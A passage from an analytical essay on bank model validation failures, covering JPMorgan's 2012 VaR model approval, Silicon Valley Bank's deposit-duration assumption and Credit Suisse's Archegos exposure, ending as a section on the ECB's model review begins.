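The test has weaknesses that the table does not show. Bad days in markets tend to come together, so a flawed model can get through a quiet year with no exceptions and then have a dozen in a month. An exception counts once whether the loss was slightly above the VaR or ten times the VaR. Fee income recorded in the day's profit can also hide a trading loss, so the committee makes banks run the test again on the hypothetical result of leaving the previous day's positions unchanged, and it uses the higher of the two counts.

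A bank must also document and explain every exception. In the amber zone, the committee wants supervisors to encourage the bank to present more information about its model before they act. Even with this mechanical test, then, a supervisor has to judge the bank's explanation in the hardest cases.

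## JPMorgan's approval of a flawed risk model in 2012

In January 2012 JPMorgan Chase, then the largest US bank holding company, approved a new value-at-risk (VaR) model for a portfolio run from London. On its first day the model halved the measured risk of the unit that held the portfolio. By the end of March the portfolio had tripled in size, and by December it had lost $6.2 billion. JPMorgan's Model Review Group, whose job was to examine such models, found real defects in this one before approving it, which makes the episode more useful here than a case with no review.

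The Senate Subcommittee's *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) reconstructs the approval from emails, recorded calls and interviews. It also draws heavily on a report that a task force of the bank's own managers published two months earlier.

The unit was the Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. *JPMorgan Chase London Whale Z* (Zeissler, Bennett and Metrick, 2014) describes how the office held a cautious bond portfolio of about $350 billion and also traded credit derivatives, which work much like insurance against a company's default. One side pays regular premiums, and the other pays out if the company fails. The bank intended its Synthetic Credit Portfolio to offset some of its losses on loans, but by 2012 the traders were both buying and selling this insurance in enormous amounts. The press later nicknamed the senior trader, Bruno Iksil, the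 London Whale.

### A model built for the traders

The office's old VaR model averaged the 33 worst losses from the previous 264 trading days, which came close to a 95% VaR. The traders thought the result was too high, and they had some evidence. Patrick Hagan, the analyst who built the new model, told the investigators that losses had not exceeded the old VaR on any day in the previous year. An accurate 95% model should have produced 12 or 13 such days. If days were independent, the chance of none in 250 would be 0.95²⁵⁰, or less than one in 300,000. Days are not independent, but the old model had probably overstated the risk that year. Hagan's evidence did not show by how much, and it was of little use for judging a portfolio that was changing fast.

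The traders also had a reason to want a lower risk figure. The bank had told the office to reduce its risk-weighted assets, which determine how much capital a bank must hold. In December 2011 Javier Martin-Artajo, who oversaw the portfolio, sent his superiors a plan to cut them by $13 billion. He expected $7 billion of that to come from changing models, including $500 million from the VaR model, and only $2 billion from reducing the portfolio. The Senate Subcommittee accepted that lower results and more accurate ones were not necessarily in conflict, because the office's staff believed the existing models overstated their risk. Model reviewers most need to test people who sincerely believe a convenient result, although such people are hard to argue with.

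Hagan worked for Martin-Artajo and had never designed a VaR model before. He said he derived this one in two months from another model he was already working on, and that he felt "rushed". The bank said its policy allowed employees to design risk models for their own business units, though this was somewhat unusual. In his paper on the method, Hagan wrote that it was conservative and that its simplifications would generally lead to a higher VaR, but in practice it usually gave a lower one. He later said he could not explain the difference because he had never fully understood the old model.

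### Four days over the limit

JPMorgan's VaR limit was $125 million for the whole bank and $95 million for the Chief Investment Office. On 9 January 2012, the bank's VaR was $123 million and the office's was $88 million. The credit portfolio's VaR had risen from $76 million to $93 million since 21 December, and a risk officer in London attributed much of the rise to new trades. Martin-Artajo disputed this, replying that Hagan's model gave a figure of about $70 million and that he hoped to get the model approved "as we speak".

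On 16 January the office exceeded its own VaR limit and pushed the whole bank over its $125 million limit for four consecutive days. Irvin Goldman, the office's chief risk officer, asked his staff what had caused the breach, how they would resolve it and by when. The London risk officer answered that the new model was in the late stages of approval and would solve the problem. Goldman then told John Hogan, the bank's chief risk officer, that the traders were taking offsetting positions every day but that, "most importantly", the new model would cut the portfolio's VaR by 44%, to $57 million. The Senate Subcommittee could not identify any significant action to reduce the VaR other than changing the model.

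On 23 January, Martin-Artajo forwarded Goldman's message to Hagan with the advice to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation". The same day, the bank's risk reporting staff asked Hogan and the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, to raise the bank-wide limit to $140 million until the end of the month, when they expected the new model to be in use. Both men replied, "I approve." Dimon told the investigators that he could normally make such a decision in "seconds", relying on his risk managers. JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), a set of slides released that July, attributed the increase to the lower VaR the bank expected from the new model.

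The higher limit put the model reviewers in a difficult position, because their colleagues had told the chief executive that the breach would end by 31 January, and only the reviewers' approval could end it without any sales. If they refused, the bank would probably be back over its limit within days and everyone would know why. The harm from approving a bad model would come later and fall mostly on others. In terms of the earlier checking condition, the reviewers had little stake in finding a defect and faced serious, immediate consequences for acting on one.

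### An approval with open conditions

On 25 January, the reviewers sent the developers a draft of their findings, which listed operational and mathematical problems. For example, staff calculated the VaR by hand in spreadsheets, a process the reviewers called "error prone" and "not easily scalable". The reviewers asked for action plans to fix the problems, with a completion date for each. Nobody set any dates, and the office never completed the plans. The OCC later concluded that the plans contained essential requirements that the office should have met before it used the model.

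On 27 January staff from the bank and the office agreed by email that they should start using the model before the review was finished if the January tests looked all right. A member of the bank's model risk group told the office on 30 January that the model was approved. The bank formally approved the model on 1 February and applied it to its figures from 27 January onwards.

JPMorgan normally ran a new model alongside the old one for several months and examined any differences. According to the task force, the reviewers did not compare the two models' results. They did only limited back-testing because the office lacked the data for more. A bank representative told Senate staff that the question of testing "touched a nerve".

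A shortage of data might justify a trial period, but it is not evidence that a model works. The comparison also did not require years of records. Somebody had already made one by applying the new model to the positions of 18 January, which produced the 44% forecast. That forecast went to the chief risk officer and the chief executive as good news. The Senate Subcommittee found no sign that the reviewers had raised concerns about why the new results were so much lower.

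For 27 January, the old model gave the office a VaR of $132 million and the new one gave $66 million. When investigators showed Hagan the forecast of a 44% fall, he said the traders had been "dreaming". When they told him the actual fall was 50%, he said he was very surprised and had not known. This is a little hard to believe, because he was running the model himself, and by 2013 he had good reason to distance himself from it. Even without his testimony, a reviewer who knew that his paper had suggested a higher VaR, and that the new model's VaR was half the old one's, had an obvious reason to ask why the paper and the model disagreed.

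### Dividing by a sum instead of an average

The task force later found errors in how the model handled correlations and hazard rates, which express how likely a company is to default in a given period. One formula measured the relative change in a rate from one day to the next. According to Forensic Legibility, an anonymous website of case studies, it divided the change by the sum of the two rates instead of their average.

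Suppose a hazard rate is 2.0% on Monday, 2.2% on Tuesday, 2.1% on Wednesday and 2.3% on Thursday.

| Move | Change | Divided by the average | Divided by the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0% to 2.2% | +0.2 | +9.5% | +4.8% |
| 2.2% to 2.1% | −0.1 | −4.7% | −2.3% |
| 2.1% to 2.3% | +0.2 | +9.1% | +4.5% |

The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so the mistake halves every move. Volatility, measured here as the standard deviation of the moves, falls from 8.1% to 4.0%. The task force said the error "likely had the effect of muting volatility by a factor of two".

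This one formula may not explain the whole drop in VaR from $132 million to $66 million, although VaR rises and falls roughly in line with volatility. The new model also differed from the old one by design, and the office's VaR covered other investments besides the credit portfolio.

A reviewer could easily have exposed the mistake by entering 2.0% and 2.2% and seeing a move of about 5% instead of about 10%. Reading Hagan's paper would not have revealed the mistake if the paper described the calculation he intended.

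Another defect took even less skill to find. The model in use contained a component that Hagan had designed but the reviewers had never tested or approved. A procedural check of the model in use against the approved one would have caught it. Hagan also said he never received enough money for a database, so he typed trading data into several spreadsheets each day, often for hours, and did not notice the faulty results until April or May. The reviewers had predicted errors of this sort when they asked for automation.

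### The limit that stayed at $95 million

How strict a risk limit is depends on the model that measures the risk. Under the old model, the office's risk was $132 million, 39% over its $95 million limit. Under the new model, the same positions ​​came to $66 million, 31% below the limit. To keep the limit as strict as before, the bank would have had to cut it to about $48 million. Staff recommended lowering it to $70 million, but the bank was already reviewing all of the office's limits and did not change this one. Ina Drew, who headed the office, told the investigators that "everything can't happen at once".

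The traders used the room to take larger positions. The portfolio's net notional value, roughly the amount of insurance bought or sold after opposite positions cancel out, grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion at the end of March. On 6 April the new model put the office's VaR at $68 million, while the old one would have put it at $192 million. GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR* reported that JPMorgan initially published a first-quarter VaR of $67 million for the office, then restated it as $129 million under the old method once the size of the loss was clear. The bank dropped the new model in May.

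The Senate Subcommittee concluded that the portfolio could not have tripled without the new model. That assumes the bank would have enforced the old limit, which its conduct in January gives some reason to doubt. It raised the bank-wide limit on request, and when the traders broke the office's temporary limit of $105 million on 27 January, no one stopped them. But the bank did act on a different limit, which capped the loss from a 10% widening in credit spreads. When Drew learned on 23 March that the portfolio had breached that limit the day before, she ordered the traders to stop at once. An accurate VaR would therefore have given the bank's managers a reason to act two months earlier, though they might have ignored it.

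They did ignore another warning, which came from the bank's comprehensive risk measure, an estimate of how much the portfolio could lose in a very bad year. It rose from about $2 billion on 4 January to $6.3 billion for 22 February, although technical problems delayed the later result until March. The office's chief market risk officer told Martin-Artajo that the numbers looked like "garbage". C.S. Venkatakrishnan, the new head of the model risk group, disagreed, pointing out that the model had not changed and that $33 billion of new positions entirely explained the latest $3 billion increase.

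Venkatakrishnan had separated the effect of the model from the effect of the trades, which was the analysis missing in January. Martin-Artajo denied that the positions had grown by that much, and by the time Drew accepted the result, the traders had already made their largest trades. The eventual loss of $6.2 billion was very close to the estimate, partly by luck, since the measure described a worst case and not a forecast. But the office's risk managers had dismissed a loss of that size as difficult to imagine. Venkatakrishnan had the competence to challenge the portfolio and a sound argument, but lacked the influence to stop it in time.

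### Where the review failed

The reviewers noticed the defects visible in how the office ran the model, chiefly the manual spreadsheets, but did not ask why the measured risk had fallen so far. As Forensic Legibility argues, they also seem to have given too little weight to who had proposed the change. The unit asking for a new way to measure its risk was already over its limit. This did not prove the model wrong, but it was a good reason to demand more evidence than usual.

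The limits of the reviewers' power to enforce are harder to establish. Formally, they could have refused approval, and SR 11-7, in force since the previous April, called for banks to withhold or tightly restrict models with significant deficiencies. Once they had approved the model, they had little leverage. The office had the low VaR it wanted, and automating the spreadsheets would take money and time. The task force found that neither the reviewers nor the office's risk staff checked whether the spreadsheets had been automated. An approval that lapsed after 60 days, with the limit tied to the old model until then, would have given the office a reason to finish the work.

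JPMorgan told the investigators that it did not change the model to let its traders take more risk. It said the office had planned the project for more than a year to meet new international capital rules, and that the old model was too conservative. It conceded that the approval was "hurried". The Senate Subcommittee found clear evidence that the pressure for a quick approval came from the traders' wish to end the breach. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the bank was explaining why it started the project and the Subcommittee was explaining why the approval was rushed. The emails leave little doubt that it was rushed. Neither side disputed the effect of the change, and Dimon told Congress that the new model had "allowed them to take more risk".

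### How much two post-mortems can prove

Neither report came from a neutral party. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan's London Whale review*, called the bank's report an inside job, noting its statement that the task force's views on Dimon were "consistent with the conclusions he himself has reached". A committee of the board agreed with the substance of the report, and JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013) cautioned that others "may have a different view of the facts". The report is weak evidence that senior managers were blameless but much stronger evidence about the failed review, because the bank gained nothing by admitting that its reviewers had never compared the two models. The report found only "some evidence" that pressure had sped up the review and may have made the reviewers more willing to overlook flaws.

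The Senate Subcommittee sometimes claimed more than its evidence supported. After the bank replaced the VaR model again in 2012 and its overall VaR fell by about 20%, the Subcommittee called this part of "an ongoing pattern" of lowering VaR by changing models. But two changes are weak evidence of a pattern, and repairing a bad model might well lower VaR for good reasons.

Most of the emails date from before anyone knew how large the loss would be, so hindsight cannot have altered them, though it can affect which ones investigators choose. The written record also has gaps. In March Hagan emailed colleagues a proposal for sorting positions between two calculations to minimise the bank's capital charge. One of Venkatakrishnan's subordinates then phoned Hagan and said, "what I would do is not put these things in email." The investigators know this only because the bank recorded the call. If reviewers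 did question the fall in VaR in January, they may have done so in a conversation that nobody recorded.

Still, the case shows how the reviewers acted when a key assumption was false, which a single approval normally cannot show. They approved the model even though the assumption that its formula measured volatility correctly was false. In effect, the bank accidentally ran one trial with a seeded error, and its reviewers missed it.

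One case cannot show how often the bank's model reviewers caught flawed models. Dimon said the bank had hundreds of VaR models, and the Senate investigated this one because it was involved in a huge loss. Nobody held hearings on flawed models that the same group may have rejected, or on sound ones that it approved just as hastily. Unfinished action plans would be a poor warning sign, however damning they look here, if half of the bank's harmless models had them too.

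### The valuation review

The same portfolio also went through a price review that year. Credit derivatives do not trade on an exchange, so a bank has to estimate their value each day from dealers' quotes. If dealers will buy a contract at 100 and sell it at 104, many firms record the midpoint, 102. Zeissler and colleagues report that a junior trader, faced with losses from January onwards, began to record whichever end of the range was more favourable, which was 104 for a contract the bank owned.

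The office's own valuation staff and the bank's Controller, who was responsible for its accounts, reviewed these prices, and neither objected. The Controller's office saw that the valuations had drifted from near the midpoint to the favourable edge, and it put the difference at $512 million, but it found the practice consistent with the rest of the industry's.

A reviewer who checks the valuations one at a time can approve all of them, because a price at the edge of the dealers' range is still inside it. It is more informative to check which side of the midpoint the prices fall on. If honest estimates were equally likely to fall on either side, the chance of ten in a row being favourable would be about one in a thousand. Such runs are more common when the prices of similar contracts move together, but that would not explain why the valuations moved towards the edge just as the losses began.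 The OCC's old advice about one-sided errors in mortgage forecasts also applies here.

The model reviewers never looked at the comparison that would have exposed the problem. The Controller's office made the right comparison, but its review still failed because it judged the result by whether other firms did the same. In July 2012, after the task force found evidence that the traders had not priced the positions in good faith, the bank cut its reported first-quarter revenue by $660 million.

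### What the supervisors examined

Zeissler and Metrick (2014) explain in *JPMorgan Chase London Whale E* that the OCC was the office's main supervisor because the office invested surplus deposits from the national banks that the OCC regulates. JPMorgan sent the agency copies of internal emails about the proposed VaR model at the time. According to the Senate Subcommittee, the OCC asked no questions about the model and did not investigate it.

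After the losses, examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) found that the bank was using several VaR models that it had not properly reviewed, and others that lacked the required regulatory approval. The OCC called the bank's management of VaR models "an unsafe and unsound banking practice", and its head capital markets examiner called the way the bank had put the new model into operation "shocking". One OCC expert said the timing of the model change was "no coincidence" and regarded the change as part of the trading strategy. Most of the facts behind these judgements already existed in January, but nobody at the OCC had asked for them.

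The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervised the parent company, had identified risks in the office's trading years before. In a 2014 report quoted by beSpacific, a legal research site, the Federal Reserve's inspector general said that the New York Fed had planned to review the office's trading in 2008 and to examine its governance and risk management in 2010. Another Federal Reserve team had recommended a full examination in 2009. None of the three took place. The New York Fed also didn't discuss the risks with the OCC, although Federal Reserve guidance called for it to do so, and the inspector general called this a missed opportunity.

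An examination in 2010 might have shown how the office set its limits and who was responsible for them, and it would have given the OCC a reason to read the January emails more carefully. It could not have caught the model, which Hagan built in 2011. In autumn 2013, JPMorgan agreed to pay US and British regulators $1.02 billion over the affair, including $300 million to the OCC and $200 million to the Federal Reserve.

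## Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse: risks seen but not acted on in time

JPMorgan's model reviewers did not ask why the measured risk had halved. At Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse, people noticed the risk that mattered, in one case years before the loss, but too little changed. Both banks had breached their own limits and responded partly by changing how they measured the risk.

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and the venture capital funds that invest in them. According to the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), the bank's assets grew from just over $50 billion at the start of 2018 to more than $200 billion in 2021. It put much of the new money into government bonds and mortgage securities that paid low fixed rates for years. When interest rates rose in 2022, those securities lost value. California's banking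 regulator closed the bank on 10 March 2023, and the failure cost the deposit insurance fund an estimated $16.1 billion.

### How the assumed life of deposits changes the measured risk

A bond loses value when new bonds pay a higher rate. Duration measures how much it loses. A bond with a duration of 4 loses about 4% of its value when rates rise by one percentage point. A bank's economic value of equity (EVE) is the present value of what it will receive on its assets minus the present value of what it will pay on its deposits and other debts. The bank measures its interest-rate risk by recalculating EVE after a hypothetical jump in rates.

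Deposits have a duration too, although customers can withdraw most of them on any day. Suppose a start-up keeps $1 million in an account that pays no interest. If market rates rise from 1% to 3%, the bank gains because it is funded at well below the market rate, and it gains more the longer the money stays. The EVE calculation counts this gain as a fall in the value of what the bank owes. If the start-up withdraws the money or moves it to an account that pays interest, the gain disappears. No contract fixes how long the money will stay, so the bank has to assume a length of time.

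A hypothetical bank has assets of 200 and deposits of 185, which leaves equity of 15. Its assets have a duration of 4, and interest rates rise by two points.

| | Deposit duration 1 | Deposit duration 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in value of assets (200 × 4 × 0.02) | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| Fall in value of deposits (185 × duration × 0.02) | 3.7 | 11.1 |
| Loss of economic value | 12.3 | 4.9 |
| Loss as a share of equity | 82% | 33% |

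The longer duration cuts the measured loss by 60%, but the bank still owns the same bonds and owes the same money to the same customers. The assumption is still reasonable to include, because many deposits do stay at the bank for years. A bank that gave all its deposits a duration of zero would measure a loss of 16, more than its entire equity.

### The April 2022 change

After Silicon Valley Bank failed, the Federal Reserve, its main federal supervisor, reported that the bank had breached its limits on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. The fullest account, the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* (SVBFG is the bank's parent company), reproduces an internal chart of economic value of equity (EVE), the measure used for this long-term risk. EVE was over its limits for most of the time between September 2020 and October 2022. The board's risk committee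 received reports of these breaches, but the reviewers found no evidence that the full board knew. The board's statement of how much risk it would accept covered only net interest income, which is roughly what a bank earns on its assets minus what it pays for its funding, and only for a gradual fall in rates.

In April 2022 Silicon Valley Bank lengthened the assumed duration of its deposits, relying on a consultant's study and some in-house analysis. The Federal Reserve judged the change poorly supported. Most of the deposits were recent, so the bank had little history for predicting how long they would stay, and its customers were unlike those of other banks. Interest rates were also rising quickly, which tends to shorten the life of deposits because customers gain more by moving their money.

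The change stopped the breaches only temporarily. The bank's managers were more worried about a recession and falling rates, an understandable worry in early 2022, and between March and July they removed the hedges that protected the bank's income against rising rates. Meanwhile, customers spent their cash or moved it into accounts that paid interest. This shortened the deposits' true duration soon after the bank had assumed a longer one, and the measure went over its limits again.

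The Federal Reserve did not mention any validator's opinion on the April change. But it said that the bank's financial risk group worked with the business more as a collaborator than as a challenger, and that the bank did no back-testing of its interest-rate models and little sensitivity testing. A basic sensitivity test would have produced something like the two columns in the table above.

Internal audit did better. From December 2020 it reported incorrect data, weak governance of the interest-rate models and an inaccurate figure for the bank's income exposure, but it "did not have the internal stature to drive remediation". Correcting the data would not have exposed the deposit assumption, though better governance of the models might have.

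The bank did something similar with its liquidity stress test, which estimates whether it could meet withdrawals in a crisis. At the end of August 2022, the test showed a shortfall of roughly $18 billion over 30 days. In October, managers adopted new methods that reduced the 30-day requirement by about $13 billion. The Federal Reserve said their intent was unclear but that changing a model's assumptions was not an appropriate way to get back within a limit. Fed supervisors knew about the new methods and planned to evaluate them in 2023.

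### Three years of notes and one finding

Federal Reserve examiners saw the EVE breaches in their 2020, 2021 and 2022 examinations. In 2020 an examiner proposed an advisory because the bank was not escalating or fixing them. Examiners also noted the missing back-tests and sensitivity tests, but they raised all this only in written advisories or spoken observations, never in a supervisory finding, which is a formal instruction to correct a problem. A single examiner had two or three weeks to cover interest-rate risk and the investment portfolio, and sometimes liquidity and model risk as well.

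In January 2022 the bank told its supervisors that it was considering longer deposit durations. The proposal did not match the bank's actual experience, according to the later review. In April the bank also gave them a list of gaps in how it managed interest-rate risk, including limited scenarios and poor data. The supervisors documented no concerns. They had discussed a full examination of interest-rate risk in 2022 but postponed it to the third quarter of 2023 to examine governance and liquidity first.

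Other Federal Reserve staff had also noticed the problem. The Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics* describes an internal report from late 2021 that recorded the EVE breach, and another from June 2022 that listed the banks with the largest unrealised losses relative to their capital. Silicon Valley Bank was on that list and was bigger than any bank ranked above it.

Supervisors issued their first formal finding on interest-rate risk on 15 November 2022. The bank's model had predicted that rising rates would increase its income, but in October managers told the supervisors that income was about to fall. They called the simulations unreliable because they had got the direction wrong. The bank had never back-tested the model. The supervisors also planned to downgrade the bank's rating for market risk, but the bank failed before they sent the letter.

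On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Customers asked to withdraw about $42 billion the next day and another $100 billion the day after. In their unfinished 2023 review, supervisors had already objected to the bank's assumption that many withdrawals in a crisis would come only after the first month. Their worst case moved an extra $27 billion of withdrawals into the first 30 days. A stricter test would have been better, but it probably would not have prepared anyone for a run that fast.

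### Why the examiners were slow

The Federal Reserve concluded that its supervision of Silicon Valley Bank had been "too deliberative" and too focused on gathering more evidence in a "consensus-driven environment". Supervisors in San Francisco had the authority to change the bank's ratings but in practice sought agreement from staff in Washington. A new team that took over in 2021 found serious weaknesses within months but hesitated to downgrade a bank that their colleagues had just rated satisfactory. An informal enforcement agreement took more than seven months to draft, and the bank failed before receiving it.

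Waiting for more evidence is especially dangerous with this kind of risk, because the most convincing evidence is the loss itself. Supervisors kept Silicon Valley Bank's management rating at satisfactory partly because the bank was profitable and its weaknesses had not yet led to losses. But the bonds that made the bank vulnerable to higher interest rates also earned it money while rates stayed low.

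The Federal Reserve also blamed a 2018 law that relaxed the rules for banks of this size, and a policy change that left examiners feeling they needed more proof before they acted. The American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* disputed this and instead blamed inflation and the Federal Reserve's own rate rises. Those explain why the bonds lost value, but not why nobody acted when a measure of exactly that risk was over its limit. The evidence for the policy explanation is not strong either. It comes largely from interviews with staff who had reason, after the failure, to stress the pressure they had been under, and the Federal Reserve conceded that it was hard to judge how much the changes had mattered.

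Testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023) raised a more damaging objection, that examiners had neither prioritised their directives nor aimed them at the financial risks that caused Silicon Valley Bank to fail. When it failed, the bank had 31 open supervisory findings on safety and soundness, about three times as many as its peers, but only one of the findings described in the Federal Reserve's review was about its interest-rate models. The Federal Reserve OIG partly agreed, finding that the team for large banks tended to concentrate on risk management and its processes, and that examiners should have looked much harder at how rising rates would affect the bank's securities.

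Examiners did challenge some of the bank's assumptions, so the charge is not entirely fair. In November 2021, they told Silicon Valley Bank that its liquidity stress test used unsuitable assumptions about deposits, partly drawn from banks that were not comparable. Five months later, the bank adopted a more optimistic assumption about the same deposits in its interest-rate model, and supervisors did not raise the same objection.

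### Archegos and the milder scenario

Archegos Capital Management invested the fortune of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager in New York. Its default in March 2021 cost Credit Suisse about $5.5 billion. The bank's board appointed a special committee of four directors, whose lawyers conducted more than 80 interviews and collected over 10 million documents for Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021).

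Archegos made large bets on a few stocks, mostly through swaps. In a swap, the bank pays the client any gain on a stock and the client pays the bank any loss, so the bank is safe as long as the client can pay. The bank takes a deposit, called initial margin, to protect itself against default. In 2019 Credit Suisse agreed to cut Archegos's standard margin on swaps from an average of 20% to 7.5%. The dollar amount stayed fixed for the life of each swap, typically two years, so if a $100 million position doubled in value, the $7.5 million deposit covered only 3.75% of it. By September 2020 Archegos's average swap margin had fallen to 5.9%.

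Credit Suisse had two main limits on what it could lose if Archegos defaulted. Potential exposure, estimated at 95% confidence, had a limit of $20 million but reached $203 million in April 2020 and $528 million in August. The loss in a stress scenario, after subtracting margin, had a limit of $250 million but stood at $828 million on 22 July.

Staff had some reason to distrust the potential-exposure figures. The bank had changed its method in January 2020, and some of the alarming results that followed turned out to come from bad data. The larger error, however, was an underestimate. On 5 March 2021, about three weeks before the default, a newer version of the model put the bank's potential exposure to Archegos at roughly $220,000.

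Credit Suisse had stress-tested its exposure to Archegos with a scenario called "Severe Equity Crash", in which shares fall 30% in developed markets and 45% in emerging markets. At the end of August 2020, the head of the trading business's own risk unit, who had spent several years in a sales role covering Archegos, asked to use "Bad Week" instead, with falls of 20% and 30%. He argued that a shorter period of stress made sense because Archegos held liquid shares in large companies and the bank could terminate the swaps on any day. The credit risk department, which was independent of the business, agreed. The bank used the milder scenario until February 2021, although Archegos was still at nearly twice its limit under it.

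Anyone could have checked the argument about liquidity. The right to end a swap today does not help a bank sell the underlying shares today. On 1 September, four of Archegos's positions at Credit Suisse were each equal to two to four days of total market trading in the stock. Archegos had also told the bank in April that it held similar positions with six other banks, all of which would be selling if it defaulted. In the bank's next annual review, Archegos itself estimated that liquidating its portfolio would take two weeks to a month.

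The bank also encouraged Archegos to bet against stock indexes to offset its bets on individual companies. Suppose a client bets $10 billion on a few stocks and $6 billion against the index. If everything falls 30%, the client loses $3 billion on the stocks and gains $1.8 billion on the index, for a net loss of $1.2 billion. If only its own stocks fall 30%, it loses the full $3 billion. The standard scenarios assumed that whole markets fell together, so the index bets reduced the measured risk far more than the actual risk.

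### Warnings, and a committee without deadlines

Risk staff at Credit Suisse objected to the bank's exposure to Archegos. On 1 September 2020 the credit risk department told the business that it was "beyond full" on Archegos at existing margins. Two days later an analyst in the department complained to his supervisor that everyone in the business's own risk unit whom he would "trust to have a backbone" had left. In February 2021 an analyst inside that unit warned its head that if one of the big stocks ran into trouble, "all brokers would be looking to exit simultaneously". The reply did not address the warning, and the head later said he had never focused on that part of the message.

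The credit risk department wanted $1 billion of extra margin that month. The head of the business's risk unit answered that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business". The bank asked Archegos for $750 million and got $500 million. It had a contractual right to demand more margin on three days' notice, and its staff cited that right several times as a reason not to worry, but the business regarded using it as a "nuclear" option. Archegos brought in about $16 million of revenue in 2020, and the bank's loss was more than 340 times that.

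After another fund's default cost it $214 million in March 2020, Credit Suisse created a committee for this problem. At the committee's first meeting, on 29 September, senior executives heard that Archegos was over its limits and that the business and the risk department had agreed what to do. The executives set no deadline for ending the breaches or for reporting back. They assigned two follow-up tasks, one of which was to calculate how much margin was missing, but nobody did either. One member told the investigators that the committee had no "teeth".

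The committee did not discuss Archegos again until 8 March 2021, when Archegos's positions at the bank had reached about $21 billion, compared with $5 billion for the next-largest client in the same business. This time it set a deadline. The bank would ask for another $250 million if Archegos had made no progress towards a stricter margin system by the middle of the following week. The business had already sent Archegos a proposal that called for about $1.3 billion, and an internal calculation under the rules for Archegos's ordinary share trading had come to $3 billion. The deadline passed and the bank never collected the $250 million. Between 11 and 19 March it returned $2.4 billion of surplus margin that Archegos was entitled to withdraw. On 25 March, Archegos told the bank it could not meet its margin calls, which totalled more than $2.8 billion.

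The special committee wrote that these executives had been willing to "largely rubber-stamp" the business's plans. The committee's findings about people at the top, like those in JPMorgan's own report, need more caution than its findings about the risk staff. The Risk.net article *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse's Archegos mess* pointed out that US rules required a governing body to review quarterly reports on risk exposure, and that the investigators had not addressed whether anyone at the bank did so.

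### Telling a justified change from a convenient one

Silicon Valley Bank responded to its breach by changing an assumption inside the model, much as JPMorgan had responded to its own with a new VaR model. Credit Suisse changed the scenario, and then the limits. It twice approved a temporary limit increase for the subsidiary that held the swaps, then moved them to another subsidiary that accepted more risk. In February 2021, having just downgraded Archegos's credit rating, it raised the potential-exposure limit from $20 million to $50 million, although its guideline for clients with the new rating was no more than $10 million. It also doubled the scenario limit from $250 million to $500 million. A director who sees a limit double knows that the bank has decided to accept more risk, whereas a longer deposit duration looks like a technical improvement.

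Some model changes made after a limit breach are correct. A model that overstates risk will breach its limit more often than one that understates it, so honest corrections made after a breach will lower the measured risk more often than they raise it. As at JPMorgan, the timing of a change is a reason to ask for more evidence, but it doesn't prove the change is wrong.

A reviewer can learn more by working out how favourable the assumption has to be for the bank to stay within its limit. Suppose the bank in the earlier table may lose no more than 40% of its equity, or 6, when rates rise two points. Its deposits then need a duration of at least (16 − 6) / 3.7, or 2.7. If the study's plausible range runs from 1.5 to 3.5, the evidence does not rule out a duration below 2.7, so the bank cannot claim to be within its limit. A validator who asks only whether 3 is a reasonable assumption will probably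 be told that it is, and could miss this problem.

She can also make the developers say in advance what would prove them wrong. In April 2022, Silicon Valley Bank could have agreed to return to the old duration if balances in accounts that paid no interest fell by a stated amount within six months. Client deposits were already declining in the second quarter. The bank could have kept applying its limit to the old measure until the results came in, which would have meant holding fewer long-term bonds or more hedges for a few months.

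A justified change should also end when the reason for it does. Credit Suisse cut Archegos's swap margin in 2019 because the swaps were then mostly bets on falling prices, which offset the shares Archegos owned. By May 2020 the swaps were, on balance, a bet on rising prices. The business left the low margin in place, although nobody needed a model to see that the original reason for it had gone.

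### The cases nobody investigates

Both inquiries, like those into JPMorgan, took place because the losses were enormous. The law requires an inspector general to review a bank's supervision when its failure costs the insurance fund more than $50 million, but a bank that avoids failure because a validator rejected its deposit assumption gets no such review.

At Credit Suisse, one warning sign was common. In October 2020, the bank's internal auditors found 1,004 open breaches of credit limits. The 180 caused by new trading or collateral activity had been open for 47 days on average, and the 824 caused by market movements for 100 days. An executive who treated every long-standing breach as an emergency would have had to respond to hundreds, nearly all of them harmless. The size of the Archegos breach, at more than 25 times the limit, may have been a better signal, but the auditors' totals do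 not separate large breaches from small ones.

Silicon Valley Bank's neglect of economic value of equity (EVE) is also an unreliable warning sign. After the failure, the Risk.net article *Hear no EVE, see no EVE* found that most US banks' disclosures also focused on earnings alone, and most of those banks survived. The Federal Reserve acknowledged that it is difficult to separate the causes of a single event.

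Archegos allows a partial comparison because several banks dealt with the same client in the same week. Nomura lost about $2.9 billion, Morgan Stanley about $1 billion and UBS $774 million, while Deutsche Bank, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs reported immaterial losses. According to Archegos, Credit Suisse was the only one of its banks that did not adjust swap margins as positions changed. If that is true, stricter margins cannot fully explain why some banks lost less, since others that had them still lost heavily. It would help to know what risk staff at the three least-affected banks had demanded, and whether their traders had resisted.

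Even at Credit Suisse, a successful challenge might have looked like a mistake. If the risk department had insisted on the full $3 billion in February 2021, Archegos might well have taken its business elsewhere, and the bank would have lost a client it expected to bring in $40 million that year.

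## What examiners found across many banks

The inquiries into JPMorgan, Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse all followed disasters. Examiners who review many banks at once mostly see models that have not caused one, so their findings better show how common weak validation is. The largest such review was in the euro area, where the European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the biggest banks.

Between 2017 and 2019, the ECB and national supervisors carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks. They examined models that supervisors had already approved and the banks were using to calculate how much capital they needed. The ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) reports more than 5,800 findings, nearly 30 per investigation, and rates about 30% of them as severe. The ECB still concluded that banks could keep using their models, although it restricted some of them.

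### What the review did to capital

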